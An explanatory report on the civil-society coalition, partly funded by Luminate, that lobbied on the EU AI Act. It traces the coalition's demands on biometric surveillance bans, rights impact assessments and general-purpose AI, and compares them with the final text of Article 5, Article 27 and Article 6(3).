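# Luminate-funded civil society and the EU AI Act negotiations

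## What was being negotiated, and which groups campaigned together?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers adopted it in 2024. During the negotiations, a coalition of digital-rights and social-justice groups campaigned to change the text, mainly to protect people whom AI systems monitor, score or sort. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network, and Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, coordinated the coalition. Several foundations financed its members, including Luminate, the philanthropy of Pierre and Pam Omidyar.

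### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission based its proposal for the AI Act mainly on the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for the internal market. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* says that some governments were already considering national rules for AI, and that a patchwork of them would hinder trade and leave companies unsure of the law. Protecting fundamental rights was also a declared aim, but the proposal followed the model of product-safety law. Under that model, a manufacturer shows before sale that a product meets set requirements, usually by following technical standards, and public authorities police the market afterwards. Most duties in the proposal therefore fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market.

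How heavy those duties were depended on the risk category. The Commission proposed to prohibit four practices outright:

- manipulating people subliminally in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people, with the same harm condition;
- social scoring by public authorities;
- police use of live ("real-time") remote biometric identification in public spaces, meaning the recognition of people at a distance by face or other bodily traits. This ban had exceptions.

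The next category was high-risk systems, which were either safety components of products that already needed an outside check, such as medical devices, or stand-alone systems in eight listed areas, including education, policing and migration. Providers had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Among the stand-alone systems, only remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor. Providers of the others would carry out the conformity check themselves and then enter the system in a public EU database.

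There was a lighter duty to ensure that people knew when they were dealing with chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or deepfakes. All other AI systems had no new obligations.

Someone whom a high-risk system had wrongly flagged gained no right to an explanation or a remedy from this text. The Commission's position was that data-protection and anti-discrimination law already protected such people, and that the AI Act would complement those laws and make them easier to enforce. The coalition thought this inadequate, because AI systems are opaque and those who run them hold far more power than those on the receiving end. Its members also objected that a provider cannot foresee every use. Much of the harm, they argued, arises with the deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its own work. (The 2021 proposal called deployers "users".)

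### From proposal to law

The Parliament and the Council have equal say over such a law, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal. Each first settles its own position, and then negotiators from both meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on one text.

Outsiders had an early chance to comment in the summer of 2021, when the Commission invited feedback on its finished proposal. EDRi (2021) responded in August with recommendations addressed to the Parliament and the Council, because they would now revise the proposal.

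The Parliament offered the widest access. Its Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees shared the file. Their co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were responsible for drafting the Parliament's position and released a draft report on 20 April 2022. Other members could then table amendments, including wording supplied by a campaign group or a company. The committees adopted their text in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, with the first trilogue due that evening.

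The Council, which had adopted its position half a year earlier, on 6 December 2022, was much harder for campaigners to reach. Officials from the member states worked through the proposal article by article in a working party whose papers were not public. One leaked paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), contains Belgium's comments on the first 29 articles. It is marked LIMITE, a restricted category, and says it is for "a specific community of recipients". Campaigners often learned what governments wanted only when something leaked. According to Scoop's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*, a leak shortly before the coalition published its first joint statement suggested that the Council meant to narrow the definition of AI drastically. A year later the Council's official position did narrow it. The Council was also harder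 to follow because its position took shape in 27 capitals, whereas a group could follow two parliamentary committees from Brussels.

Outsiders had no seat in the trilogues, but they could brief negotiators between sessions and publish appeals. The last session ran for 37 hours, according to Agence Europe (2024), and produced a political deal in December 2023. The Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* file, the Council endorsed the Act in May 2024, and it was signed on 13 June, published on 12 July and entered into force 20 days later, on 1 August. The prohibitions were to apply after six months and the rules for general-purpose AI after twelve, while some high-risk duties had up to 36 months. On 7 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's timeline, negotiators provisionally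 agreed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones some of the obligations.

### The groups and one of their funders

EDRi had 47 member organisations in 2022, according to its *Annual Report* for that year. One of them, Access Now, coordinated the coalition with EDRi. The third regular author of joint positions was AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decision-making.

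The main partners brought specialisms or national footholds:

- Panoptykon Foundation is a Polish group that works on surveillance.
- Bits of Freedom is its Dutch counterpart in digital rights.
- The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) joined EDRi as an affiliate, a first step towards membership, in 2022.
- PICUM, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants, had its deputy director elected to EDRi's board in the same year.
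- The European Disability Forum represents organisations of disabled people.
- The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) works on the laws that govern civil society and brought expertise on national security.

The group drafting the coalition's statements changed over time. ICCL and ECNL were not among the ten organisations that drafted the first statement in 2021, but EDRi (2023) listed both, along with Amnesty International, among the 14 drafters of an appeal to the Parliament in April 2023. By then ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, had left the drafting group.

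Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Pam Omidyar established Luminate, a global foundation, in 2018. It grew out of a programme of their Omidyar Network, and Luminate's *On Trust and Transparency* lists data and digital rights among the foundation's four fields of work. Luminate funded groups in this field directly, and names Privacy International, an EDRi member, among its grantees. It also funded groups through the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations.

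### The joint statement of 30 November 2021

The coalition set out its programme seven months after the proposal, in a text that Amnesty International published as *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The signatories made nine demands:

1. Lawmakers should let all the risk lists change. Under the proposal the Commission could add high-risk systems only within the eight fixed areas, and could not extend the lists of prohibited practices or of systems with transparency duties. The signatories also wanted healthcare and insurance to become high-risk areas.
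2. The prohibitions should go much further. Remote biometric identification in public spaces should be illegal for everyone, live or from recordings, without exceptions. New bans should cover emotion recognition, discriminatory biometric categorisation, inferring character or beliefs from bodily data, crime prediction, and risk profiling of migrants. The ban on social scoring should extend to private companies.
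3. Users of high-risk systems should have duties of their own, including a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use.
4. Users should register each deployment in the EU database, so that the public could find out where a system operates and for what purpose. People should be told when a high-risk system affects them.
5. People should gain a right not to be subject to prohibited or non-compliant systems, a right to an explanation and a right to an effective remedy. Public-interest organisations should be able to lodge complaints that trigger an investigation.
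6. Every AI system, whatever its risk, should be accessible to people with disabilities.
7. Companies should disclose the resources that AI systems consume and the greenhouse gases they cause.
8. Technical standards should settle technical questions only. The drafters objected to leaving matters such as bias to the European standards organisations, which they called opaque private bodies "largely dominated by industry actors".
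9. The last demand gathered several gaps. Lawmakers should delete an exemption for the EU's large-scale IT systems, bind EU companies whose systems affect people abroad, protect the data of people under guardianship and pay for proper enforcement. The Commission had foreseen between one and 25 full-time posts per member state.

EDRi called these points a "baseline agreement" in a note under its own version, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), and added that some signatories held more specific or more extensive positions. Such differences were probably unavoidable, since the signatories ranged from Human Rights Watch and the App Drivers and Couriers Union to the Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on the risks of very advanced AI.

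The core text of the statement is the same in every version, but the number of signatories varies. The drafters counted 114 in the statement itself, while AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* has a numbered list of 115. EDRi announced the launch as "EDRi and 119" others, which makes 120, and by 2022 AlgorithmWatch and its partners were citing 123. Late signatures are the most likely explanation. EDRi's list includes several names missing from AlgorithmWatch's, such as JustPeace Labs and the Italian group Privacy Network, and it ends with the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, out of alphabetical order.

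### Fifteen papers and a division of labour

In spring 2022 the coalition turned its demands into 15 issue papers, because a statement of principles is of limited use to a member of Parliament who has to file amendments. The paper on impact assessments, which EDRi drafted with eight partners, shows the format. It has separate columns for the Commission's text and the replacement, and it includes a new article in legal language that a member could copy whole.

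EDRi's *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* lists all 15 papers, and Access Now gives a fuller account of who led the drafting.

| Subject of the paper | Who led or shared the drafting |
|---|---|
| Updating the risk categories | Access Now |
| Ban on remote biometric identification | EDRi, Access Now |
| Safeguards for permitted biometric uses | EDRi, Access Now |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Access Now, EDRi, European Disability Forum |
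| Limits on biometric categorisation | Access Now, EDRi |
| Ban on predictive policing | Fair Trials, EDRi |
| Migration and border control | Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, Statewatch, researcher Petra Molnar |
| User duties and impact assessments | EDRi |
| Rights and redress | EDRi |
| Public transparency | AlgorithmWatch |
| Transparency towards affected people | Panoptykon |
| Environmental transparency | AlgorithmWatch |
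| Accessibility | European Disability Forum |
| Military and national-security uses | ECNL |
| Technical standards | No lead named |

EDRi or Access Now led or co-led nine of the papers, including all those on biometrics. Specialist groups contributed much of the rest. Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice, covered predictive policing, and PICUM covered borders.

The groups used the papers in direct lobbying. When the co-rapporteurs published their draft report in April 2022, the coalition scored it against the nine demands and pressed members of Parliament on the gaps. Campaigners from Reclaim Your Face, which sought a ban on biometric surveillance, met members in person before the deadline for amendments. According to EDRi, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs (the members who follow a file for the other political groups) also tabled some amendments that ICCL had suggested. EDRi co-hosted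 a policy forum on discrimination with the news site Euractiv and the Open Society European Policy Institute, and ECNL commissioned an opinion survey in 12 EU countries on governments' use of AI. Most of this comes from EDRi's own annual report, which is also meant to impress funders, though tabled amendments are on the public record.

The coalition had fewer opportunities to influence the Council. On 17 October 2022 its members wrote to Ivan Bartoš, the Czech minister leading the Council's negotiations, and to his colleagues in the other capitals. Their letter, Amnesty International's *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), listed protections missing from the draft. Seven weeks later the ministers adopted a position that went against the coalition on major points. They excluded national security, defence and military uses from the AI Act, and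 they exempted systems in listed areas from the high-risk rules if they were unlikely to cause serious harm. Yet the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), also announced a ban on social scoring by private actors, registration duties for some public bodies that use high-risk systems, and a route for complaints to the authorities. The coalition had asked for versions of all three in 2021, but ministers may not have taken them from the coalition, since other parties could have wanted the same things.

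National groups were the natural channel to governments, and EDRi's reach across countries was also valuable in Brussels. Filomena Chirico, a Commission official quoted in the annual report, credited the network with supplying "facts and examples from across Europe". But the report's clearest cases of national lobbying concern a different law, the proposed regulation on child sexual abuse material. On that proposal, epicenter.works influenced the Austrian parliament to adopt a binding resolution, and the Dutch parliament passed a motion on encryption after Bits of Freedom campaigned. On AI, the report has more about building capacity. EDRi funded AI work at Bits of Freedom, and its Greek member Homo Digitalis secured a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to hire a full-time director.

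### The trilogue statement of July 2023

Once the trilogues had begun, the coalition wrote its next joint statement as a guide to choosing between two rival texts. Thirteen organisations drafted Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, and about 150 signed it, including the drafters.

It repeated many of the 2021 demands, including the full biometric ban, impact assessments, public registration and rights of complaint. It dropped the demands on environmental disclosure and technical standards, and instead responded directly to the Council. The signatories asked negotiators to reject the blanket exemption for national security and to remove the exceptions that ministers had added for police and border authorities.

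The signatories fought hardest against the extra filter in the high-risk rules. They argued that if developers could decide whether their own systems posed a "significant" risk, large companies would under-classify their products and the AI Act would gradually become self-regulation. They wanted to restore the Commission's original rule, under which being on the list was enough to make a system high-risk, even though the same coalition had called the Commission's risk-based approach "dysfunctional" in 2021.

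The 2021 statement did not cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, the coalition asked for clear obligations on the providers of these systems, so that the burden would not fall on smaller companies and users further down the supply chain.

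## Did the groups win a ban on biometric surveillance?

The groups won several partial bans, but not the general ban they had campaigned for. In 2021 they demanded a ban without exceptions on live and retrospective identification by both police and companies. The demand also covered emotion recognition, which infers feelings from faces, voices or gestures; biometric categorisation that sorts people by traits such as ethnicity or sexuality; and predictive policing, which forecasts who will offend or where.

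The Commission's proposed ban on live biometric identification by police had three exceptions. Police could use it to search for crime victims and missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in any of 32 types of offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The ban did not cover use by shops or stadiums, or searches of recordings.

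The Commission conceded in the proposal's recitals that live identification can make people feel constantly watched and deter them from demonstrating. The coalition argued that exceptions do not remove this harm, because a system used to find one missing child has to scan every face that passes the camera.

### From the first open letter to the migration campaign

In January 2021, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, EDRi and 61 other groups wrote to it asking for "red lines" in the law, including bans on biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. EDRi was already leading Reclaim Your Face, a campaign that started in November 2020 and grew to more than 110 organisations in 25 EU countries, according to Reclaim Your Face (2024).

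The Reclaim Your Face campaign's main public tool was a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign. EDRi reported that the petition closed in 2022 with just over 78,000 signatures. The campaign later described itself as representing "over a million people" who want a ban. The petition does not support that figure, though the campaign may have been counting the supporters of its member organisations.

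Access Now ran a parallel campaign, Ban Biometric Surveillance. More than 170 organisations signed its June 2021 open letter, which called for a worldwide ban and addressed companies and investors as well as governments.

Support inside the EU institutions probably mattered more than signatures. In June 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. Parliament asked for something similar in a non-binding resolution that October, by 377 votes to 248, so the campaigners had a potential majority before the committees began drafting. The co-rapporteurs' draft report of April 2022 added a ban on predictive policing, which EDRi attributed to its recommendations, but left the facial-recognition exceptions unchanged.

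Campaigners therefore concentrated on the amendments. In September 2022, twenty-four members of the leading committees publicly demanded a ban on remote biometric identification. They were a small share of Parliament's roughly 700 members, but committee members write the text the rest vote on. According to EDRi, the liberal Renew group said campaigners had helped bring about a "change of mood" on the subject.

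Austria adopted almost all of EDRi's position on biometric surveillance and was the only government to dissent from the Council's common position. EDRi attributes this partly to its Austrian member, epicenter.works. The Czech presidency also accepted some of the campaign's proposals on biometric terminology. But the Council can adopt its position over a single state's objection, and that position still kept the police exceptions.

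In 2022, EDRi formed a separate campaign on migration, #ProtectNotSurveil, with Access Now, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab, a Canadian research group. They gathered support from 195 organisations and individuals for stronger rules at borders. Border agencies use or test AI to profile travellers for risk, try to detect lies and forecast where people will cross. Campaigners feared that authorities would use such forecasts to intercept people before they could claim asylum. EDRi also paid for a report by Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and borders. Statewatch put EU spending on border AI at more than €340 million and examined how much of that technology the AI Act would leave unregulated.

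### What Parliament adopted and the trilogue changed

In June 2023 Parliament adopted most of what the coalition wanted on biometrics. It deleted every exception to the ban on live identification and extended the ban to private companies. The centre-right European People's Party tried to restore exceptions for missing people and terrorist threats, but failed. Parliament let police search recordings in serious cases with a court's approval, which fell short of the coalition's demand. It also did not ban risk profiling of migrants.

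| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Ban for police, three exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, three exceptions with tighter conditions |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk | Ban, except for police in serious cases with court approval | High-risk, with an authorisation rule for police |
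| Emotion recognition | Transparency duty; high-risk in policing and migration | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education |
| Categorisation by sensitive traits | Transparency duty | Ban | Ban for listed traits, with an exemption for law enforcement |
| Predicting who will offend | High-risk | Ban | Ban if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | No specific rule | Ban | Ban |

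Governments argued that police needed exceptions for emergencies. When a child is missing or an attack is imminent, hours matter, and software can compare faces far faster than officers watching screens. A total ban would deny police the tool even where a judge thought it justified. Ministers had also wanted to allow live identification to protect critical infrastructure, which the Commission had not proposed.

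The coalition replied that a city cannot install such a system only for the emergency, because the cameras, software and watchlists have to be in place beforehand and remain afterwards. False alerts also increase with the size of the crowd. If a system wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alerts a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers, perhaps without one correct match. Governments can answer that an officer checks each alert, which limits wrongful arrests. But people who are wrongly flagged may still have to identify themselves to police, and everyone else is still scanned.

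In the trilogue of December 2023, Parliament's negotiators gave up the full ban and obtained tighter conditions on the exceptions.

### Article 5, clause by clause

Article 5 of the AI Act contains the prohibitions. Police may use live identification in public spaces only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
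- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of serious offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police must also complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment, register the system and notify the national regulators of each use. No one may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

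These conditions are tighter than those of 2021, which covered twice as many types of offence, had a lower sentence threshold and set no deadline in urgent cases. Article 5 also doesn't itself authorise police to use the exceptions. A member state must first pass its own law, and it may choose a stricter one or none. Part of the argument therefore moves back to the member states. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) reported, for instance, that facial recognition was in dispute in Italy in July 2026.

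The ban on live identification does not cover private companies. A shop that wants to recognise its customers has to comply with data-protection law, which generally forbids using biometric data for this purpose but has exceptions. The coalition gained nothing on this point beyond what the Commission had proposed.

The clause on predictive policing bans forecasts that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software that supports an officer's assessment of someone already linked to a crime by objective facts remains legal. Software that forecasts where crimes will occur without assessing individuals is also still legal. The coalition had objected to both kinds. Because of the word "solely", a police force can add another factor and argue that the ban no longer applies.

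Emotion recognition is illegal in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Police and border guards may still use it. The clause on biometric categorisation forbids inferring a person's race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data. It does not cover sorting biometric data in law enforcement.

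The ban on indiscriminately scraping facial images from the internet or security-camera footage has the fewest qualifications. It targets the method that the American company Clearview AI used to build its face-search service. EDRi's members had already fought Clearview under data-protection law. According to EDRi, the Greek regulator fined the company €20 million after a complaint by Homo Digitalis and its allies.

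### One suspect, one railway station

Suppose police are looking for a man suspected of armed robbery and believe he will pass through a city's main station. The station's cameras may already use AI to count passengers or spot abandoned luggage. *Kamera widzi tłum, algorytm szuka twarzy. UE stawia twardą granicę* (Kaźmierczak, 2026) distinguishes such uses from the far more intrusive practice of comparing passers-by with a database of faces.

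Police can use live biometric identification to search for a suspect only if national law permits it. If a man suspected of armed robbery is expected at a station, they can ask a judge for permission to search for him there for a limited time, because armed robbery is on the list of eligible offences. If he is due in ten minutes, they can switch the system on first and apply within 24 hours. Shoplifting is not on the list, so a judge could not authorise the search if he were suspected of that instead.

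The ban does not apply when police run biometric identification software over recorded footage. Article 26(10) governs those searches and covers suspects in any criminal offence, including shoplifting. Police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a possible suspect, provided they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. An officer with a still image of an unknown robber could run it through a database without asking anyone under this rule. Article 26(10) does forbid untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

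The case for the lighter rule is that delay leaves time for checks and that police have always examined recordings after a crime. The coalition thought the rule was a serious mistake. Its joint assessment, AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), argued that searches of recordings are just as invasive as live ones. They may be more invasive in one respect, since police can reconstruct who attended a demonstration weeks earlier. The assessment also said that the rule's threshold, mere suspicion of any crime, is lower than the one in existing data-protection law.

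An Austrian case lends some support to that last point. Police there compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation against an innocent person. After a complaint, the data-protection authority ruled the search unlawful, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. Article 26(10) leaves police data-protection law in force, so such complaints remain possible. They may be the main protection for some time, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postpones Article 26(10) along with other high-risk duties.

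The AI Act counts a search with "limited short delays" as live, not as a search of recordings, so that police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few seconds. Commission guidelines of February 2025 treat a delay as significant, and the search as no longer live, at least once the person has probably left the place. By that test, a search that returns a name while the person is still there is live, even if an officer uploaded the picture by hand.

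### National security and borders

None of these rules applies to a system that a state uses exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. The exclusion, in Article 2(3), covers private contractors as well as public agencies. Governments defended it by citing the EU treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The coalition accepted that security can justify exceptions but wanted authorities to justify each one. According to AlgorithmWatch and its partners, the blanket exclusion contradicts the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and would let a government introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the AI Act's safeguards.

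The Court ruled in 2020 that invoking national security does not by itself put a measure beyond EU law. But that case concerned telecoms companies that had to hand over data, so the coalition's argument is stronger for private contractors than for an intelligence service that runs its own cameras. Because the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for national security, if police use the same system against ordinary crime, the AI Act applies to that use. As the coalition pointed out, however, the law creates no procedure for checking whether a government's claim of national security is genuine.

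In their joint assessment, AlgorithmWatch and its partners were harsher on migration, concluding that none of the bans applies to it in a meaningful way. The high-risk list leaves out fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration in order to stop it, and the EU's large migration databases have until 2030 to comply. Border authorities also register their systems only in a non-public section of the EU database. #ProtectNotSurveil thus achieved less than the facial recognition campaign. It had also started from a weaker position, because even Parliament had not adopted its main demands.

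In April 2024, the coalition concluded that the partial bans were an "important signal" that the EU would draw red lines, but that their loopholes might legitimise the practices they were meant to stop. Its members objected in particular that the AI Act paves the way for states to legalise some live facial recognition for the first time. That is a fair political prediction, but legally the exceptions only permit a state to pass such a law, and before 2025 no EU-wide rule specifically prohibited police from using live facial recognition. The coalition also noted that EU companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

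### Hungary and the first test of the ban

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Within weeks Hungary, then governed by Viktor Orbán, passed a law that seemed to conflict with them. The law, whose obvious target was Budapest Pride, let police ban public events that show homosexuality or gender change to minors, and it set fines of up to €500 for attending a banned event. It also allowed facial recognition to be used on anyone suspected of a petty offence, according to eucrim's *Hungary*.

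If police identified marchers in real time, they would clearly breach the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch, which petitioned the Commission to intervene, pointed out that the Act's exceptions do not cover prosecuting misdemeanours. The penalties also fall well below the four-year threshold: organisers of a banned march faced at most a year in prison, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

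The dispute was about timing. Euronews (2025) reported that Hungarian police submit an image and an algorithm searches a database for matches. A Commission spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether the use was live or retrospective, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The Hungarian authorities maintained that their system does not work in real time. Civil-liberties groups called this misleading, because even a search with a short delay can affect how people behave while they are still in the street. The Commission's guidelines support the groups' position if results arrive during the march. If police waited until the next day, Article 5 would not prohibit the search, and the rule for recordings was not yet in force.

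Police do not appear to have used the technology at the march in June 2025. Kárpáti, in *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*, a summary of a commentary in the Brussels outlet EUobserver, reports that trucks carrying the cameras were visible along the route but that the authorities did not use their powers. An estimated quarter of a million people took part, so many that the authorities took action only against organisers, including Budapest's mayor. They later dropped those cases, according to Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*. The law may still have deterred others from coming, but attendance figures cannot measure that.

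The same conflict arose that autumn over a smaller march in the city of Pécs. On 30 September 2025 ECNL, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Liberties, a European network of rights groups, asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings, which can bring a state before the Court of Justice. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) based the request on the AI Act and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Accounts of the dispute from June 2026 mention no such case under the AI Act.

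Change came mainly through an election and a different area of EU law. In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's 2021 restrictions on LGBTQ+ content, on which the Pride ban relied, violate EU law. Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister in May, and Budapest Pride took place in June without restrictions, although the surveillance law was still in force. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that six organisations had asked the new government to restore the old facial-recognition rules and then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify using the technology.

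On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament repealed the ban on "promoting" homosexuality, by 139 votes to 51 according to *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026). Robson mentions no change to the facial-recognition law in his account of the vote. The 2025 amendment lets the police use facial recognition for every petty offence, not only attendance at a banned march, so they would keep that power until parliament repealed it separately.

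## What became of the demands for rights impact assessments and general-purpose AI rules?

On issues other than surveillance, the coalition asked mainly for duties rather than bans, and two of these duties entered the AI Act in a limited form. Public bodies and some companies will have to assess how a high-risk system may harm people's rights, but they will not have to consult those people. In 2026 the EU postponed this requirement, along with most other duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027. Developers of general-purpose AI models already have binding duties. The coalition took up general-purpose AI later than the Council did.

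### From the 2021 proposal to Article 27

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Because so much depends on how a system is used, the coalition wanted every deployer, public or private, to carry out an assessment "before each deployment". Access Now's *civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* said deployers should also publish the assessment and "meaningfully engage civil society and affected people".

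One objection during the negotiations was that EU data-protection law already requires an impact assessment when using personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, found this unconvincing. He wrote that organisations carrying out data-protection assessments give minimal attention to other rights. For example, an employer might examine how long it keeps applicants' CVs but not whether its software marks down women who took parental leave.

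Parliament adopted most of the demand for rights impact assessments in June 2023. Its text required deployers to plan how to reduce the harms they had identified, and to refrain from using the system if they could not. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies also had to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond. In the trilogue, Parliament's negotiators kept the duty to carry out assessments but lost many of these requirements.

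| | Coalition | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of high-risk systems | All except deployers in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some banks and insurers |
| Affected people | Mandatory consultation | Involvement as far as possible, except by smaller companies | No duty to consult |
| Harm the deployer cannot reduce | Duty to judge whether it is acceptable | No use of the system | No express rule |
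| Publication | Full assessment | Summary, by public authorities and the largest platforms | Summary, by public authorities other than police and migration authorities |

Private companies count as providers of public services if they work in areas such as education, healthcare, social services or housing, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. The other private companies that must carry out an assessment are those that use AI for credit scoring, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, according to *EU AI Act unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, need no assessment. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with AI doesn't need one either, although hiring is a high-risk area.

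### A city that scores welfare claimants

Until 2021, Rotterdam used software that gave welfare claimants fraud scores so that inspectors could focus on those with the highest scores.

Under the coalition's version, the city would first ask claimants' associations and anti-poverty groups how the scores might affect people. It would then judge whether the expected harm was compatible with fundamental rights, prevent what harm it could, and publish the full assessment before calculating any scores.

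Under the final law, the city works through six points, which the European Commission's *Article 27* sets out:

1. how it will use the score in its own procedures, for instance to choose whom inspectors visit;
2. for how long and how often it will use the system;
3. which groups the system is likely to affect, such as single parents or recent immigrants;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, such as repeated investigations of innocent people;
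5. how its staff will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

The city then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard questionnaire, which the Commission's AI Office has to design. The city does not have to wait for approval. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or one done by the provider, whereas the coalition wanted a new assessment for each deployment. The city must update the information if circumstances change.

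It must also register its use of the system in the public EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Claimants have a right to know that the city uses the system in decisions about them. If a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them, they can ask for an explanation of its role.

### The coalition's objections

In its April 2024 assessment, published by AlgorithmWatch, the coalition took credit for convincing the institutions that impact assessments were needed, but doubted that Article 27 would prevent violations. Its members wrote that a deployer has to list the risks but does not have to decide whether they are acceptable or prevent them where possible. The sixth point covers measures to take once a risk materialises, when the harm has probably already happened. The city could therefore record that its scores may single out immigrants, describe a complaints procedure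 and go ahead.

Mantelero interprets the same omission differently. The AI Act lets providers leave some risk in a high-risk system if they judge it acceptable, as chemical regulation does with hazardous substances. Article 27 does not mention acceptability, and he concludes that deployers may not accept a high risk to fundamental rights in exchange for economic benefits. He also thinks they must use the results to prevent or reduce harm. If regulators and courts agree, the article is stronger than the coalition feared. But this isn't explicit in the text, and a city official filling in the questionnaire will probably follow the six points. Anti-discrimination law applies to the scores either way, though claimants may have to go to court to rely on it.

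The coalition also complained that negotiators removed mandatory consultation late in the process. The recital now says only that deployers "could" involve affected groups and independent experts where appropriate. Consultation takes time and money, and a small municipality may not know whom to ask. But people who have been through a fraud investigation know things about the procedure that the vendor and the welfare office don't.

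Its third complaint was that the public cannot find out from the database whether police, migration or border authorities use a high-risk system. The database's non-public section covers these authorities, and none of them has to publish a summary. Secrecy can stop suspects from learning how to evade a police tool, which is a good reason to withhold technical details but a weaker reason to hide the tool's existence.

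The April 2024 assessment also criticised the complaint rules, saying that public-interest organisations could not lodge complaints. This seems too pessimistic, since Article 85 of the final text allows complaints from any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect an infringement, which should include a claimants' association.

### The filter for high-risk systems

All these duties depend on a system being high-risk in the first place. Under the Commission's proposal, every system on the list was. Article 6(3) of the final law lets a provider decide that a listed system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The system must do one of four things:

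- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A program that sorts job applications by date could pass this filter, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The vendor of the city's fraud score cannot use the filter for the same reason. The vendor might instead argue that its system is not on the list, because the score only selects people for inspection and officials decide about benefits later. The list covers systems for granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits, so regulators may have to settle whether that includes selecting people for inspection.

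The argument for the filter was that the list covers broad areas in which much of the software does trivial work. Without a filter, a small company that sells a tool for converting CVs into a standard format would face the same paperwork as one that sells automated hiring decisions. The coalition, which had already warned of self-regulation in 2023, blamed the filter on "heavy industry lobbying".

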